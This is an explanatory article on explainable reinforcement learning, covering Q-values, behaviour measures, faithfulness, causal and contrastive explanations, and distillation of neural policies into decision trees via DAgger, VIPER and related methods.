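# Explaining reinforcement learning policies with interpretable function classes, decomposed action values and causal models

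## What is being explained when a reinforcement learning agent is explained?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. It has produced systems that beat professional players at board and video games, and researchers also apply it to driving, robotics and power grids. In most of these systems, a neural network stores what the agent has learned in a great many numerical weights, and nobody can tell from the weights why the agent chose an action. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to provide those reasons in other ways. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and found no agreement on how to classify them, partly because a request to explain an agent can mean several different things.

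### States, rewards and values

*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) uses a driving simulator in which the agent drives a car on a four-lane highway with fifty other vehicles ahead. At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the *state*, which here gives the position and velocity of its own car and of the four closest vehicles ahead. (Strictly, this is an observation, because it leaves out the other forty-six vehicles.) The agent then picks one of five *actions*: move left, move right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The simulator works out what happens next and returns a *reward*, a number for that step alone. A collision subtracts 1 point, speed adds up to 0.4, and keeping to the right adds up to 0.1.

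The usual formal description is a Markov decision process, a tuple $(S, A, T, R, \gamma)$. $S$ and $A$ are the sets of states and actions, $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The agent's aim is a high *return*, the sum of rewards from now on, in which the *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks the later ones:

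$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. Two averages of the return do most of the work in the field:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a]$$

The *value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The *action value* or Q-value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Many agents choose actions directly from their Q-values. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes one example, the deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the Q-value of every action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

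To see what a Q-value leaves out, shrink the highway to two states. In the *blocked* state a slow lorry is ahead, and in the *clear* state the road is empty. On the clear road the car earns 1 point for speed at every step, for ever. Behind the lorry it can stay put, for 0.4 of a point, or swerve into the next lane, which takes it to the clear road but carries a collision risk that costs 3 points on average. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and let the policy be to swerve. The clear road is then worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, and

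$$Q(\text{blocked}, \text{swerve}) = -3 + 0.9 \times 10 = 6$$

$$Q(\text{blocked}, \text{stay}) = 0.4 + 0.9 \times 6 = 5.8$$

The second line contains a 6 because a Q-value measures the return when the agent takes one action and then goes back to its policy, so "stay" means staying once and then swerving. Staying behind the lorry permanently would be worth only 4.

The car swerves because 6 is more than 5.8, but a passenger would learn almost nothing from that explanation. Suppose a second car drives on a road where swerving carries no risk and the clear lane gives a reward of only two thirds of a point per step. Its Q-values are also 6 and 5.8, so it swerves too. The first car accepts a serious risk of collision to go faster and the second risks nothing, but the Q-values don't show this difference because each one combines speed and collision risk into a single sum.

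### One action, a whole policy, or a habit

The question "Why did the car swerve?" may be about one moment, the policy as a whole, or the training that produced the policy. Rachum and colleagues pooled three earlier surveys and counted papers by what they set out to explain: 192 dealt with whole policies, 105 with single actions, 17 with the learning process, 11 with one run of events and 3 with the agent's objective.

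They argue that none of these fits a recurring pattern, such as a car that swerves too readily. Their clearest example is a music recommender with millions of songs that plays *The Final Countdown* in answer to 10% of all queries. No single play needs explaining, because the song is a reasonable choice. An explanation of the entire policy would obscure the fault by also covering everything the recommender does well. So they treat *behaviour* as something to explain in its own right, with four properties: it consists of actions the agent tends to choose, it recurs across episodes, it comes in degrees, and it concerns only some situations or some aspects of the action.

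A behaviour measure is any function $m$ that assigns a number to a policy, with a higher number for a stronger tendency toward the behaviour. To measure tailgating, for example, one can collect scenes in which the car is close behind another and average the probability that the policy does not slow down. Because the scenes are fixed, one can compute such a measure without running the simulator and calculate how a small change to each network weight would raise or lower it.

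To study collisions, Rachum and colleagues chose six scenes in which moving left, moving right or speeding up led to a crash two steps later, and averaged the agent's probability of taking the fatal action. They also followed the agent through training. In the first million steps, it learned to slow down and keep right, and survival rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By four million steps, survival had reached 0.85. The agent then learned to drive faster and crashed more, because the extra speed gained more reward than the extra crashes lost.

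BXRL provides a way to pose questions but does not yet include a method for answering them. It is also easy to choose the wrong scenes. For example, a measure of overtaking that uses scenes in which the agent is 20 metres behind another car will give a misleadingly low score to a policy that overtakes at 10 metres.

### Readable policies and added explanations

People can read some policies directly. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) describes an interpretable model as one whose form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or respects known structure in its domain. For policies, this usually means restricting them to an *interpretable function class*, such as small decision trees, short programs or linear rules. The alternative is to leave the network as it is and add an explanation afterwards, called a "post-hoc" explanation.

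A surrogate, a readable policy that imitates an opaque one, can either replace the original policy or describe it. Saulières lists 34 works that train surrogates and 54 that learn a readable policy directly. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a surrogate explains the approximation, not the original policy. How much this matters depends on how the surrogate is used. Suppose a decision tree is trained to imitate a neural network that drives a car. If engineers replace the network with the tree, the tree is the policy. If the network keeps driving, the tree only describes it, based on the states the network visited while the tree was learning. The description may therefore fail in unfamiliar situations, which is often when people want an explanation.

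Readable form is also a matter of degree. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model *simulatable* if a person can work through its calculations in reasonable time, and he separates two senses of this. One concerns the effort of working out a single decision, the other the size of the whole model. They can come far apart. A full decision tree ten levels deep has 1,023 tests, of which any one decision uses ten, so a patient reader can check why the car swerved this time and still have no idea what it will do next week. Lipton concludes that a deep tree or a long rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network. He adds that the inputs need a meaning too: a test on the brightness of one pixel is easy to carry out and explains very little. (Researchers have since turned simulatability into measurable quantities such as the size of a program or the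 time it takes to run.)

### Whether the explanation is true

An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it is true of the agent it is meant to explain. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They wrote about language processing, but their argument also applies to other systems. They imagine a system that highlights sensible-looking words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the system and would do better at their task, even though the highlights have no connection with how it reached its answers. So neither better user performance nor people's judgment that an explanation seems right can establish that the explanation is faithful.

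Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even models described as interpretable by design should be treated with suspicion until someone checks that claim. If a decision tree drives a car, the branch shown to a reader is the one that determined the car's action. But if the tree's test for "obstacle within 20 metres" relies on a neural detector that also fires on shadows, the reader will wrongly believe that the car responds only to obstacles at that branch.

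The common check for surrogates is *fidelity*, the share of decisions on which the copy and the original agree. Using it to test reasoning requires the strong assumption that two models which always decide alike also reason alike. Fidelity also does not measure whether the copy captures the original's purposes. A tree copied from either of the two cars behind the lorry would match its original perfectly, but nothing in the tree would distinguish the risky driver from the safe one.

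Because every explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg expect all explanations to be somewhat unfaithful. They propose grading a method's faithfulness by task or by region of the input instead of passing or failing the method as a whole. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the proxies for it rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models.

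### "Why this rather than that?"

People seldom want the complete causes of an event. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of the philosophy and psychology of explanation, they ask *contrastive questions* of the form "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is the foil, even when they leave Q unsaid. "There was a lorry ahead" is a good answer to "why did the car swerve rather than carry on?" but a poor answer to "why did it swerve rather than brake?", because the lorry is just as good a reason to brake. An answer to the second question has to cite something that favours swerving over braking, perhaps an empty lane or a reward for speed.

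A foil is an alternative outcome, whereas a *counterfactual*, in the causal sense, describes what would have followed in a particular case if the cause had been different. The two are easy to confuse when explaining agents, because an action is both an outcome of the policy and a cause of what happens next. "Why did the car swerve rather than brake?" may be a question about what in the scene led the policy to choose swerving, or about what would have happened if the car had braked.

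Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions helps to distinguish these. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) labels its three levels seeing, doing and imagining. Driving logs may show that the car mostly swerves when a lorry is ahead, but if lorries cluster near junctions, the cause could be merging traffic. An *intervention* tests whether the lorry is the cause by placing one on an otherwise unchanged road and observing what the car does. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives the standard notation, $do(X = x)$, for setting a variable from outside and overriding its natural causes. A *counterfactual* question concerns a case that has already happened, such as whether a car that swerved and clipped a van would have hit anything had it braked instead. Answering it requires detailed knowledge of how each variable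 depends on the others, which a structural causal model supplies as a set of equations.

### Three accounts of one swerve

When a policy is restricted to an interpretable form, a rule can explain the agent's action. The explanation might be that a car moved left because the gap ahead was under 20 metres and the left lane was free. A reader can also see from the rule what the car would have done if the gap had been 21 metres. The rule does not explain why the threshold is 20 metres or how much reward the car can expect from moving left.

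*Reward decomposition* explains what the agent expects to gain from an action. Milani and colleagues describe how the designer writes the reward as a sum of meaningful types and the agent learns one Q-value for each type, so that $Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_c Q^\pi_c(s,a)$. For the first car behind the lorry, swerving is worth 9 for speed and −3 for collisions, and staying is worth 8.5 and −2.7. The car swerves because the extra 0.5 for speed outweighs the extra 0.3 collision penalty. For the second car, the collision value is zero for both actions, so the decomposition distinguishes two drivers that otherwise look alike. In a trained agent these numbers are estimates, and if the agent underrates the danger, the explanation will accurately reflect a mistaken expectation.

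A causal account explains an action by its consequences. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) introduced the *action influence model*, a causal model of the environment in which each arrow is labelled with one of the agent's actions. For example, swerving moves the car into a lane with a longer gap ahead, which lets it go faster. This chain would hold for any driver, so it doesn't establish that this agent swerved *because* of it. To find that out, researchers have to experiment on the agent itself, by changing its observations or internal computations and checking whether its action changes.

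The surveys classify these methods differently. Milani and colleagues put readable policies under "feature importance", alongside other explanations of single actions. They put reward decomposition and causal models under the learning process and the decision problem. Saulières puts readable policies under explanations of the whole policy, because their main product is a legible policy.

Milani and colleagues' first group also includes saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that most affect the agent's output. They are often made by blurring or masking a patch of the image and recording how much the output changes. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested what conclusions such maps can support. Their agent played Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. Its map highlighted the area around a tunnel through the bricks, which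 seemed to confirm the popular story that agents learn to aim at tunnels. When they mirrored the wall, the highlighting did not move with the tunnel. They also collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that had used saliency maps as evidence, and found further experimental support for three of them.

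## How is a neural policy copied into a decision tree?

Small decision trees are difficult to train by trial and error, so researchers often train a neural network first and then copy it into a tree. The network, called the *oracle policy*, supplies an action for any state, and a learning algorithm fits a tree that gives the same actions. This copying is called *distillation*, and the tree is called the *student*.

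A *decision-tree policy* starts with a yes-or-no test on the state, such as whether the gap ahead is under 20 metres. The answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds an action. If tests and leaves both count as nodes, the smallest tree that can choose between two actions has three nodes, one test and two leaves.

### Why plain imitation fails

The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, treats the task as ordinary classification. It records the states the oracle visits and the actions it takes, then fits the student to those pairs. Classification methods assume that training examples resemble those seen later. A policy breaks this assumption because its own actions determine which states come next. For example, an oracle that always keeps to the middle of the lane when driving provides no examples of steering back from the verge. A student that drifts towards the verge has therefore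 not been trained to recover, and may well drift further.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, observed this in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, they trained a steering policy on a human expert's laps. More laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and the student learned nothing from them about recovering. In Super Mario Bros., their oracle was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The student often got stuck against an obstacle because it had no example of what to do there.

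The damage can grow with the square of the episode's length. Let $T$ be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$. If the student $\pi$ errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the states that the oracle $\pi^*$ visits, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The bound has two factors of $T$ because the student can make a mistake at any of the $T$ steps, and each mistake can affect all the steps that follow. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the bound on the extra cost is 100, which is the maximum possible cost over 100 steps. So a student that is 99% accurate on the oracle's states may still fail completely, and on some problems the cost does grow as fast as the bound allows.

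Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later showed, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that this quadratic growth depends partly on how one fits the student. With the logarithmic loss, which penalises a student for giving the oracle's action a low probability, the performance gap between the student and a deterministic oracle grows only linearly in $T$. Their main analysis assumes that the class of students contains the oracle, but a small tree can rarely represent a large network exactly. For students that cannot match their oracle, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) proves that the data contain enough information to stop errors from compounding, but that there is a limit to how far any efficient algorithm can do so.

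### DAgger: asking the oracle about the student's states

Ross and colleagues' remedy was DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The first round is plain imitation. In each later round, the current student acts, and the algorithm records each state the student reaches along with the action the oracle would have taken there. The algorithm adds these pairs to all the earlier ones and trains the next student on the whole collection. After the last round, it keeps the student that performs best in validation.

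This way, the training data also include the verge of the road and the spot right next to Mario's obstacle. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each, the kart no longer fell off the track. In a variant, the oracle makes some of the decisions during data collection, which keeps a poor early student from filling the dataset with hundreds of copies of the same dead end. This helped slightly with Mario, raising the average distance from 2,980 to 3,030 on stages about 4,250 long.

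DAgger needs an oracle that can supply actions for unfamiliar states. A human expert may find this tedious or hard, but a trained network can do it with very little computation, so DAgger suits distillation well.

Its guarantee replaces one factor of $T$ with a quantity $u$, the most that a single wrong action can cost if the oracle takes over immediately afterwards:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

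Here $\hat\pi$ is the best student of the $N$ rounds, and $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single student of the permitted form could reach on the states from all the rounds. If the oracle can recover from most mistakes within a few steps, $u$ is small. With $u = 1$ and the earlier figures, the main extra term falls from 100 to 1. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, as when a kart falls off a cliff and isn't put back, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the improvement disappears.

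### VIPER: weighting mistakes by their cost

DAgger counts every disagreement with the oracle equally, although in most tasks many disagreements barely affect the return. On an empty road, for example, a car can change lanes now or a second later with almost the same return. If a small tree uses some of its few tests to reproduce the exact moment of the lane change, it has fewer left for the states where a mistake causes a crash.

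A network that estimates Q-values contains the information needed to tell these states apart. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, used it in an algorithm called VIPER, which gives each state the weight

$$w(s) = V^{\pi^*}(s) - \min_a Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)$$

VIPER weights each state $s$ by the difference in value between following the oracle from $s$ and taking the worst available action once before returning to the oracle. A state with two actions worth 10 and 9.9 has a weight of 0.1. A state with two actions worth 10 and 0 has a weight of 10, so VIPER draws it 100 times as often when it assembles the training set.

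The full procedure takes the oracle, its Q-values, a number of rounds $N$ and a number of episodes per round $M$:

1. Run the current policy for $M$ episodes and record the states it visits, each with the action the oracle would take there. In the first round the current policy is the oracle itself.
2. Add these pairs to all the pairs from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new training set from the collection, choosing each pair with probability proportional to $w(s)$.
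4. Fit a decision tree to the new set with CART, a standard algorithm that builds a tree from the top down. At each node it looks for the test that best separates the examples by action, and then repeats the search on each side.
5. After $N$ rounds, return the tree that performs best in validation. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025), which adapts tree policies to groups of traffic signals, describes this last step as a comparison on a fresh set of episodes.

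The resampling in step 3 lets VIPER use CART unchanged. Sampling states more often when a wrong action there could lose more reward has the same effect, on average, as training on the original set with a heavier penalty for mistakes in those states.

With more than two actions, the weight can overstate how much an error matters. If three actions are worth 10, 9.9 and 0, the state gets weight 10 because of the third action. A tree that picks the second action loses only 0.1, but training penalizes this error as much as picking the third.

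### What the theory guarantees

The weight comes from a more exact measure of the student's mistakes. In any state, the real cost of the student's choice is the gap $V^{\pi^*}(s) - Q^{\pi^*}(s,\pi(s))$. Let $\ell(\pi)$ be the average of this gap over the states that the student visits in $T$ steps, and let $J$ now be the expected return with its sign reversed, so that lower is still better. Bastani and colleagues prove that

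$$T\,\ell(\pi) = J(\pi) - J(\pi^*)$$

We can see why by replacing the oracle's decisions with the student's one at a time. If the student makes the first decision and the oracle makes the rest, the expected return is lower than the oracle's by exactly the gap in the first state. If the student makes the first two decisions, the expected return falls further by the gap in the second state, which the student's own action led to. Once the student makes all $T$ decisions, the gaps add up to the whole difference in return.

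An algorithm that minimised this loss would therefore be minimising lost reward directly. But the loss is hard to optimise, so Bastani and colleagues replace it with an upper bound, the weight $w(s)$ multiplied by a penalty for disagreeing with the oracle. Running DAgger with this weighted penalty gives an algorithm they call Q-DAgger, of which VIPER is the version for trees. With high probability and after enough rounds, Q-DAgger finds a student with

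$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T\epsilon^w_N + \tilde O(1)$$

Q-DAgger's bound has no factor $u$, but each error in $\epsilon^w_N$ is weighted by the state where it occurs, unlike in DAgger's $\epsilon_N$. Suppose a tree errs on 1 decision in 100 over 100 steps, always in states with a weight of 0.1, while other states in the same task have a weight of 10. DAgger's bound applies the largest weight to every error, so it allows a loss of $10 \times 100 \times 0.01 = 10$. Q-DAgger's allows $100 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.1$. If all the errors fell in states with a weight of 10, both bounds would be 10.

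Bastani and colleagues illustrate the difference between agreement and reward with a chain of states. In a version with 30 time steps, the states run from −9 to 9 and the agent starts at 0. Moving down from state −8 gives a reward of 30, reaching the right-hand end gives 29.5, and reaching the left-hand end gives nothing. The oracle moves left to state −8 and then down. Suppose the student can represent only two policies, "always left" and "always right". "Always left" agrees with the oracle on nine of its ten decisions but receives no reward, while "always right" disagrees on nine of ten and receives 29.5. Counting disagreements would therefore favour "always left", even though "always right" has the lower exact loss.

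The example supports the exact loss more than it supports VIPER. In this chain, trying to move in a direction that does not exist ends the episode with no reward. The worst action in every state from −8 to 8 therefore loses all 30 points, so each of these states has weight 30 and the weighted count of errors still favours "always left". VIPER could avoid that policy only at its last step, and only if one of the candidate trees happened to go right.

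The guarantee also relies on DAgger's analysis, which assumes that the student's loss is convex, roughly meaning that an algorithm can reach the lowest point by always moving downhill. A decision tree's loss is not convex, because it stays flat while a threshold moves between two data points and jumps when the threshold passes one. No known learning method for trees meets the assumption, and Bastani and colleagues call their use of CART a heuristic. The bounds give a good reason for the weighting, but they do not cover the trees that VIPER produces.

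Some oracles also lack Q-values, such as those trained with policy-gradient methods, a common family of algorithms that adjust action probabilities directly. For these, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability as its Q-value. A version of reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness justifies this substitution. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) instead uses the margin between the network's two highest action scores, and cautions that the result does not literally reproduce VIPER. Both substitutes measure how strongly the network prefers one action to another, and this preference can be strong even when the choice has little effect on reward.

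### How large the trees are

The clearest test of the weighting used Pong, the Atari table-tennis game. The oracle was a deep Q-network that played from images and always won 21–0. The trees instead received a short list of numbers, such as the position and velocity of the ball and the paddle. VIPER needed 769 nodes to match the perfect score, while DAgger without the weighting needed 7,967. For an average score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. The weighting therefore made the trees much smaller in this game, although VIPER still needed about six times as many nodes to raise the average score from 20 to 21.

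Trees for other tasks needed from one test to several thousand. In cart-pole, where the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright, a tree with 3 nodes earned the maximum reward of 200. In half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, a tree needed 9,757 nodes to earn a return of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that software could check for safety, and a tree with hundreds of nodes is small for that purpose. A reader can simulate any single decision of the tree that plays Pong perfectly, since none takes more than 16 tests, but can hardly simulate the whole tree, which has 384 tests.

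### The tree as policy and the tree as description

If a distilled tree replaces its network, disagreements between the two matter only for their effect on performance, but if the tree merely describes a network that stays in control, every disagreement is an error in the description. For example, Bastani and colleagues used VIPER to distill a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, and a verification program found that the paddle could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The original network did not fail in that case. The defect mattered for using the tree to play, and they repaired it by adding a test at the top of the tree. If the tree had been used to explain the network, it would have wrongly suggested that the network had the same defect.

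Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, used decision trees to describe neural networks that controlled simulated drones. The drones exchanged messages while searching a grid for targets. A tree that used the raw observations agreed with its network on 78.2% of decisions. Adding purpose-built inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target and the content of messages, raised agreement to 97.9%, in trees with about 1,800 tests per drone. Farooq and Iqbal then calculated safety properties of the trees and examined how far these would hold for the networks.

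A tree and its network disagree on 2.1% of steps, or about four times in a 200-step episode. If every disagreement could cause a collision, the bound on the collision probability is 4.2, which rules out nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1. Farooq and Iqbal therefore ran the networks for 10,000 episodes. The trees and networks differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on the safety properties checked, but the trees captured all the targets in 43.8% of episodes and the networks in 48.2%. The disagreements clustered in crowded areas, and only 7% occurred when another drone was close enough to hit, so the close match on safety reflects where the disagreements happened to occur. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that they verified an abstraction of the networks.

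The choice of training states should also depend on what the tree is for. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses DAgger to copy an agent into a tree, then uses the tree to explain the agent. DAgger adds training data from states that the tree itself reaches, which is useful if the tree will replace the network. If the network stays in control, some of those states may never occur, and the tree uses part of its limited size to describe what the network would do in them. VIPER gives more weight to states where a wrong action does more harm, so its trees may misrepresent what the network does where little is at stake. For example, a small VIPER tree can leave out a pointless habit such as changing lanes on an empty road.

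### Smaller and differently shaped copies

Work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly tried to get more performance from each node. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) prune a tree that starts with up to 1,024 leaves. Their most successful method counts how often the policy passes through each node, removes a batch of the least-used nodes and runs the pruned policy. If the return has dropped by more than a set amount, the method restores the batch, splits it in half and tries removing each half separately. This check is necessary because some rarely used nodes are crucial, a problem that VIPER's weights also address. On cart-pole, they cut the tree to six leaves without losing performance.

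The starting trees earned much lower returns than their networks on the harder tasks. On half-cheetah, the tree's return was 5,023 and the network's was 8,898. These figures are not comparable with VIPER's because the networks and tree sizes differ. On Walker2d, a walking robot, the tree's return was 1,815 and the network's was 3,917. Pruning results were noisy. In a lunar-landing task, the average return was 237 with 1,024 leaves, 138 with 116 and 206 with 32, and individual results varied by roughly 90 to 160 points around these averages. Ringer and Tokic judged readability by counting leaves and did not test it on people.

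Another approach is to grow the tree unevenly. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) compares two kinds of tree for controlling a heat pump. In the first, every branch has the same depth and training adjusts all the tests at once, so a change near the top can disrupt all the tests below it. The second adds tests one at a time, only where they help. The trees had between 3 and 31 tests. Given enough tests, the uneven trees came closer to the original controller's reward than full trees of the same size. The evaluation covered only 14 days of data.

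*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) replaces the tree with a Voronoi partition, which divides the states into regions around central points. Each state belongs to the region whose central point is nearest. Each region has a linear rule, which multiplies every input by a fixed weight and adds the results to produce an action.

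The method begins with a single region and 100 episodes recorded from the original policy. It trains the region's linear rule to copy the actions in those episodes. Next, it uses the critic, the part of the original agent that estimates Q-values, to score the action that the rule would take in each state that lies far enough from the central point. It clusters the lowest-scoring states, and the centre of each cluster becomes the central point of a new region. Then it assigns every state to its nearest region, trains all the rules again and repeats the process.

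To test whether the critic helped, Deproost and colleagues compared this method with a version that placed new regions at random. The table gives the average return over 20 runs, with the average number of linear rules in brackets.

| Task | Original network | Regions placed by critic | Regions placed at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleGoal | 15.2 | 13.5 (3.6) | 13.4 (6.4) |
| MountainCar | 93.7 | 90.8 (5.8) | 91.9 (14.4) |
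| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 (55.9) | 160.8 (152.0) |
| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 (116.7) | 195.1 (363.8) |

The critic mainly reduced the number of rules. Random placement did slightly better on two tasks but used about two and a half times as many rules there, and on the hardest task both versions performed far worse than the network. This may be partly because all the training data come from states that the original policy visited, so nothing corrects the drift that DAgger was designed to prevent. The critic's score may also contribute, because it doesn't distinguish a poor copy from a state where even the best action has a low value. A state where the best action is worth 1 and the rule selects it scores lower than a state where the best action is worth 10 and the rule selects one worth 5, although only the second needs a better rule. VIPER avoids this by subtracting an action's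 value from $V(s)$.

On MountainCar, the result is easy to read. A weak car in a valley has to reverse up the left slope to gain enough speed for the right one. One run produced three rules, and the rule for the valley floor was

$$\text{force} = -1.846x + 39.945v - 1.567$$

where $x$ is position and $v$ is velocity. At $x = -0.573$ a stationary car gets a force of about −0.5, which pushes it left, away from the goal. Once it is moving right faster than about 0.013, the force turns positive and helps it on its way. A second rule turns the car round on the left slope, and the third pushes right with a constant force near the goal.

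The BipedalWalker policy has 24 inputs and more than 100 rules. Deproost and colleagues concede that the boundaries between regions may be too complex to offer any insight, because being in a region means only that a state is nearer to that region's central point than to any other.

All these methods take the oracle's behaviour as the target. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) points out that a small tree can perform poorly when it imitates a complex policy, because it uses its limited capacity badly. *SPOT* (2025) calls this problem an *imitation gap*, meaning that the best policy a small tree can express may behave quite differently from the best policy overall. "Always right" in the chain of states is an example. On the highway, a network might weave through traffic safely by using a dozen distances at once. A tree with three tests can't check them all, so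 it will crash if it copies the weaving. A tree of the same size that stays in its lane and brakes in time could earn more reward, even though it agrees with the network far less often.

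## Can a small decision tree be trained on reward directly?

Copying a network that weaves through traffic will not produce a small tree that stays in its lane and brakes in time. To find such a tree, an algorithm has to evaluate trees by the return they earn. Neural networks can be trained on return with gradients, which estimate how the return would change if each weight moved slightly. Training then moves the weights in the direction that increases the return. The tests in a decision tree give no usable gradient, because moving a threshold changes nothing until it passes a recorded state, and then the action changes abruptly. An algorithm also can't move gradually from testing the gap ahead to testing the speed.

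An algorithm can avoid gradients by adding tests one at a time and keeping those that help, but some tests help only in combination. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) includes a task based on the logical function XOR. In its simplest form, the states are points scattered over a square. One action is right in two diagonally opposite quarters, and the other is right in the remaining two. A right action earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns −1. Dividing the square down the middle gains nothing by itself, because either action is still wrong in half of each side. Dividing each side again, across the middle, makes it possible to choose the right action in every state. An algorithm that looks only one test ahead therefore has no basis for choosing the first division.

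VIPER trains its trees to imitate a teacher policy. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1, its trees with three levels of tests scored 0.34 on this task, even though the teacher was perfect and the best tree of that depth scores 1.

### Adding a test when the return should rise

Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019), in *Conservative Q-Improvement*, start from a single leaf and grow the tree while the agent learns. All states that reach a leaf share one Q-value per action, which the agent updates after each step. Each leaf also keeps a list of candidate tests, with running estimates of the Q-values that the two new leaves would have. The score of a candidate is

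$$\Delta = v\left[\,p_l\left(\max_a Q_l(a) - Q(a_t)\right) + p_r\left(\max_a Q_r(a) - Q(a_t)\right)\right]$$

Here $v$ is the share of steps that reach the leaf, $p_l$ and $p_r$ are the shares of those that would go left and right, and $Q(a_t)$ is the leaf's current value for the action just taken. Suppose the agent reaches a leaf on 20% of steps and its action there is worth 5. A candidate test would split these states in half. In one half another action is worth 7, and in the other no action is worth more than 5. The test's score is $0.2 \times (0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 0) = 0.2$.

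The algorithm adds the best candidate test to the tree if its score exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls slightly after each step that adds no test and returns to its starting value after each step that does. The tree therefore gains large improvements early and small ones only after the estimates have had time to settle.

Earlier methods added a test wherever it made the Q-values more accurate, whether or not the policy improved. Roth and colleagues compared their algorithm, Conservative Q-Improvement, with one of these, the Pyeatt method, on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. After 500,000 training steps, the Pyeatt method's trees averaged 194 nodes and a return of −75.7, while Conservative Q-Improvement's averaged 20 nodes and −18.6. With settings chosen to keep the trees small, Conservative Q-Improvement produced trees of seven nodes. One of those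 ten runs failed, and the other nine had an average return of −18.8.

These results come from one environment and include no neural network for comparison. The algorithm also looks only one test ahead, so on the XOR task every useful first test would score about zero. As the threshold fell, the algorithm would eventually add a test, but random error in the estimates would largely determine which one. Since the algorithm never moves or removes a test, it would have to keep that test and build on it.

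### Making the agent pay for questions

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) makes building the tree part of the agent's task. The agent begins each decision knowing only the range of each feature, for example that the gap ahead is between 0 and 100 metres. It can take an ordinary action, such as braking, or ask a question. In the simplest version, it asks whether a feature lies in the lower half of its current range. If the gap is 18 metres, one question narrows the range to 0–50 and a second to 0–25. The agent receives a small penalty for each question. Once it takes an ordinary action, the environment moves to its next state and the ranges return to their full width.

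Formally, the state of this enlarged problem contains the true state $s$ together with a lower and an upper bound for each of the $n$ features:

$$s_w = \langle s,\ l_1,\dots,l_n,\ h_1,\dots,h_n\rangle$$

The policy may use only the bounds. Every decision starts from the same bounds, so a deterministic policy always starts with the same question. Each answer leads to new bounds, for which the policy has either another fixed question or an action, so the policy is a decision tree. To write down the tree, one starts from the full ranges and follows both answers to every question until each path reaches an action. A neural network can choose the questions during training, and the tree then replaces it exactly. If the policy could also use $s$, it could base its driving on the true gap regardless of the answers, and no tree would result.

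The restriction complicates learning. Q-learning normally updates an action's value from the value of the next state. Here, the policy's input after every ordinary action is the same full set of ranges, whether the road is clear or the car is about to crash. Topin and colleagues therefore update from the value at the next point where the agent takes an ordinary action. During training, a second Q-function that takes the true state as input estimates this value.

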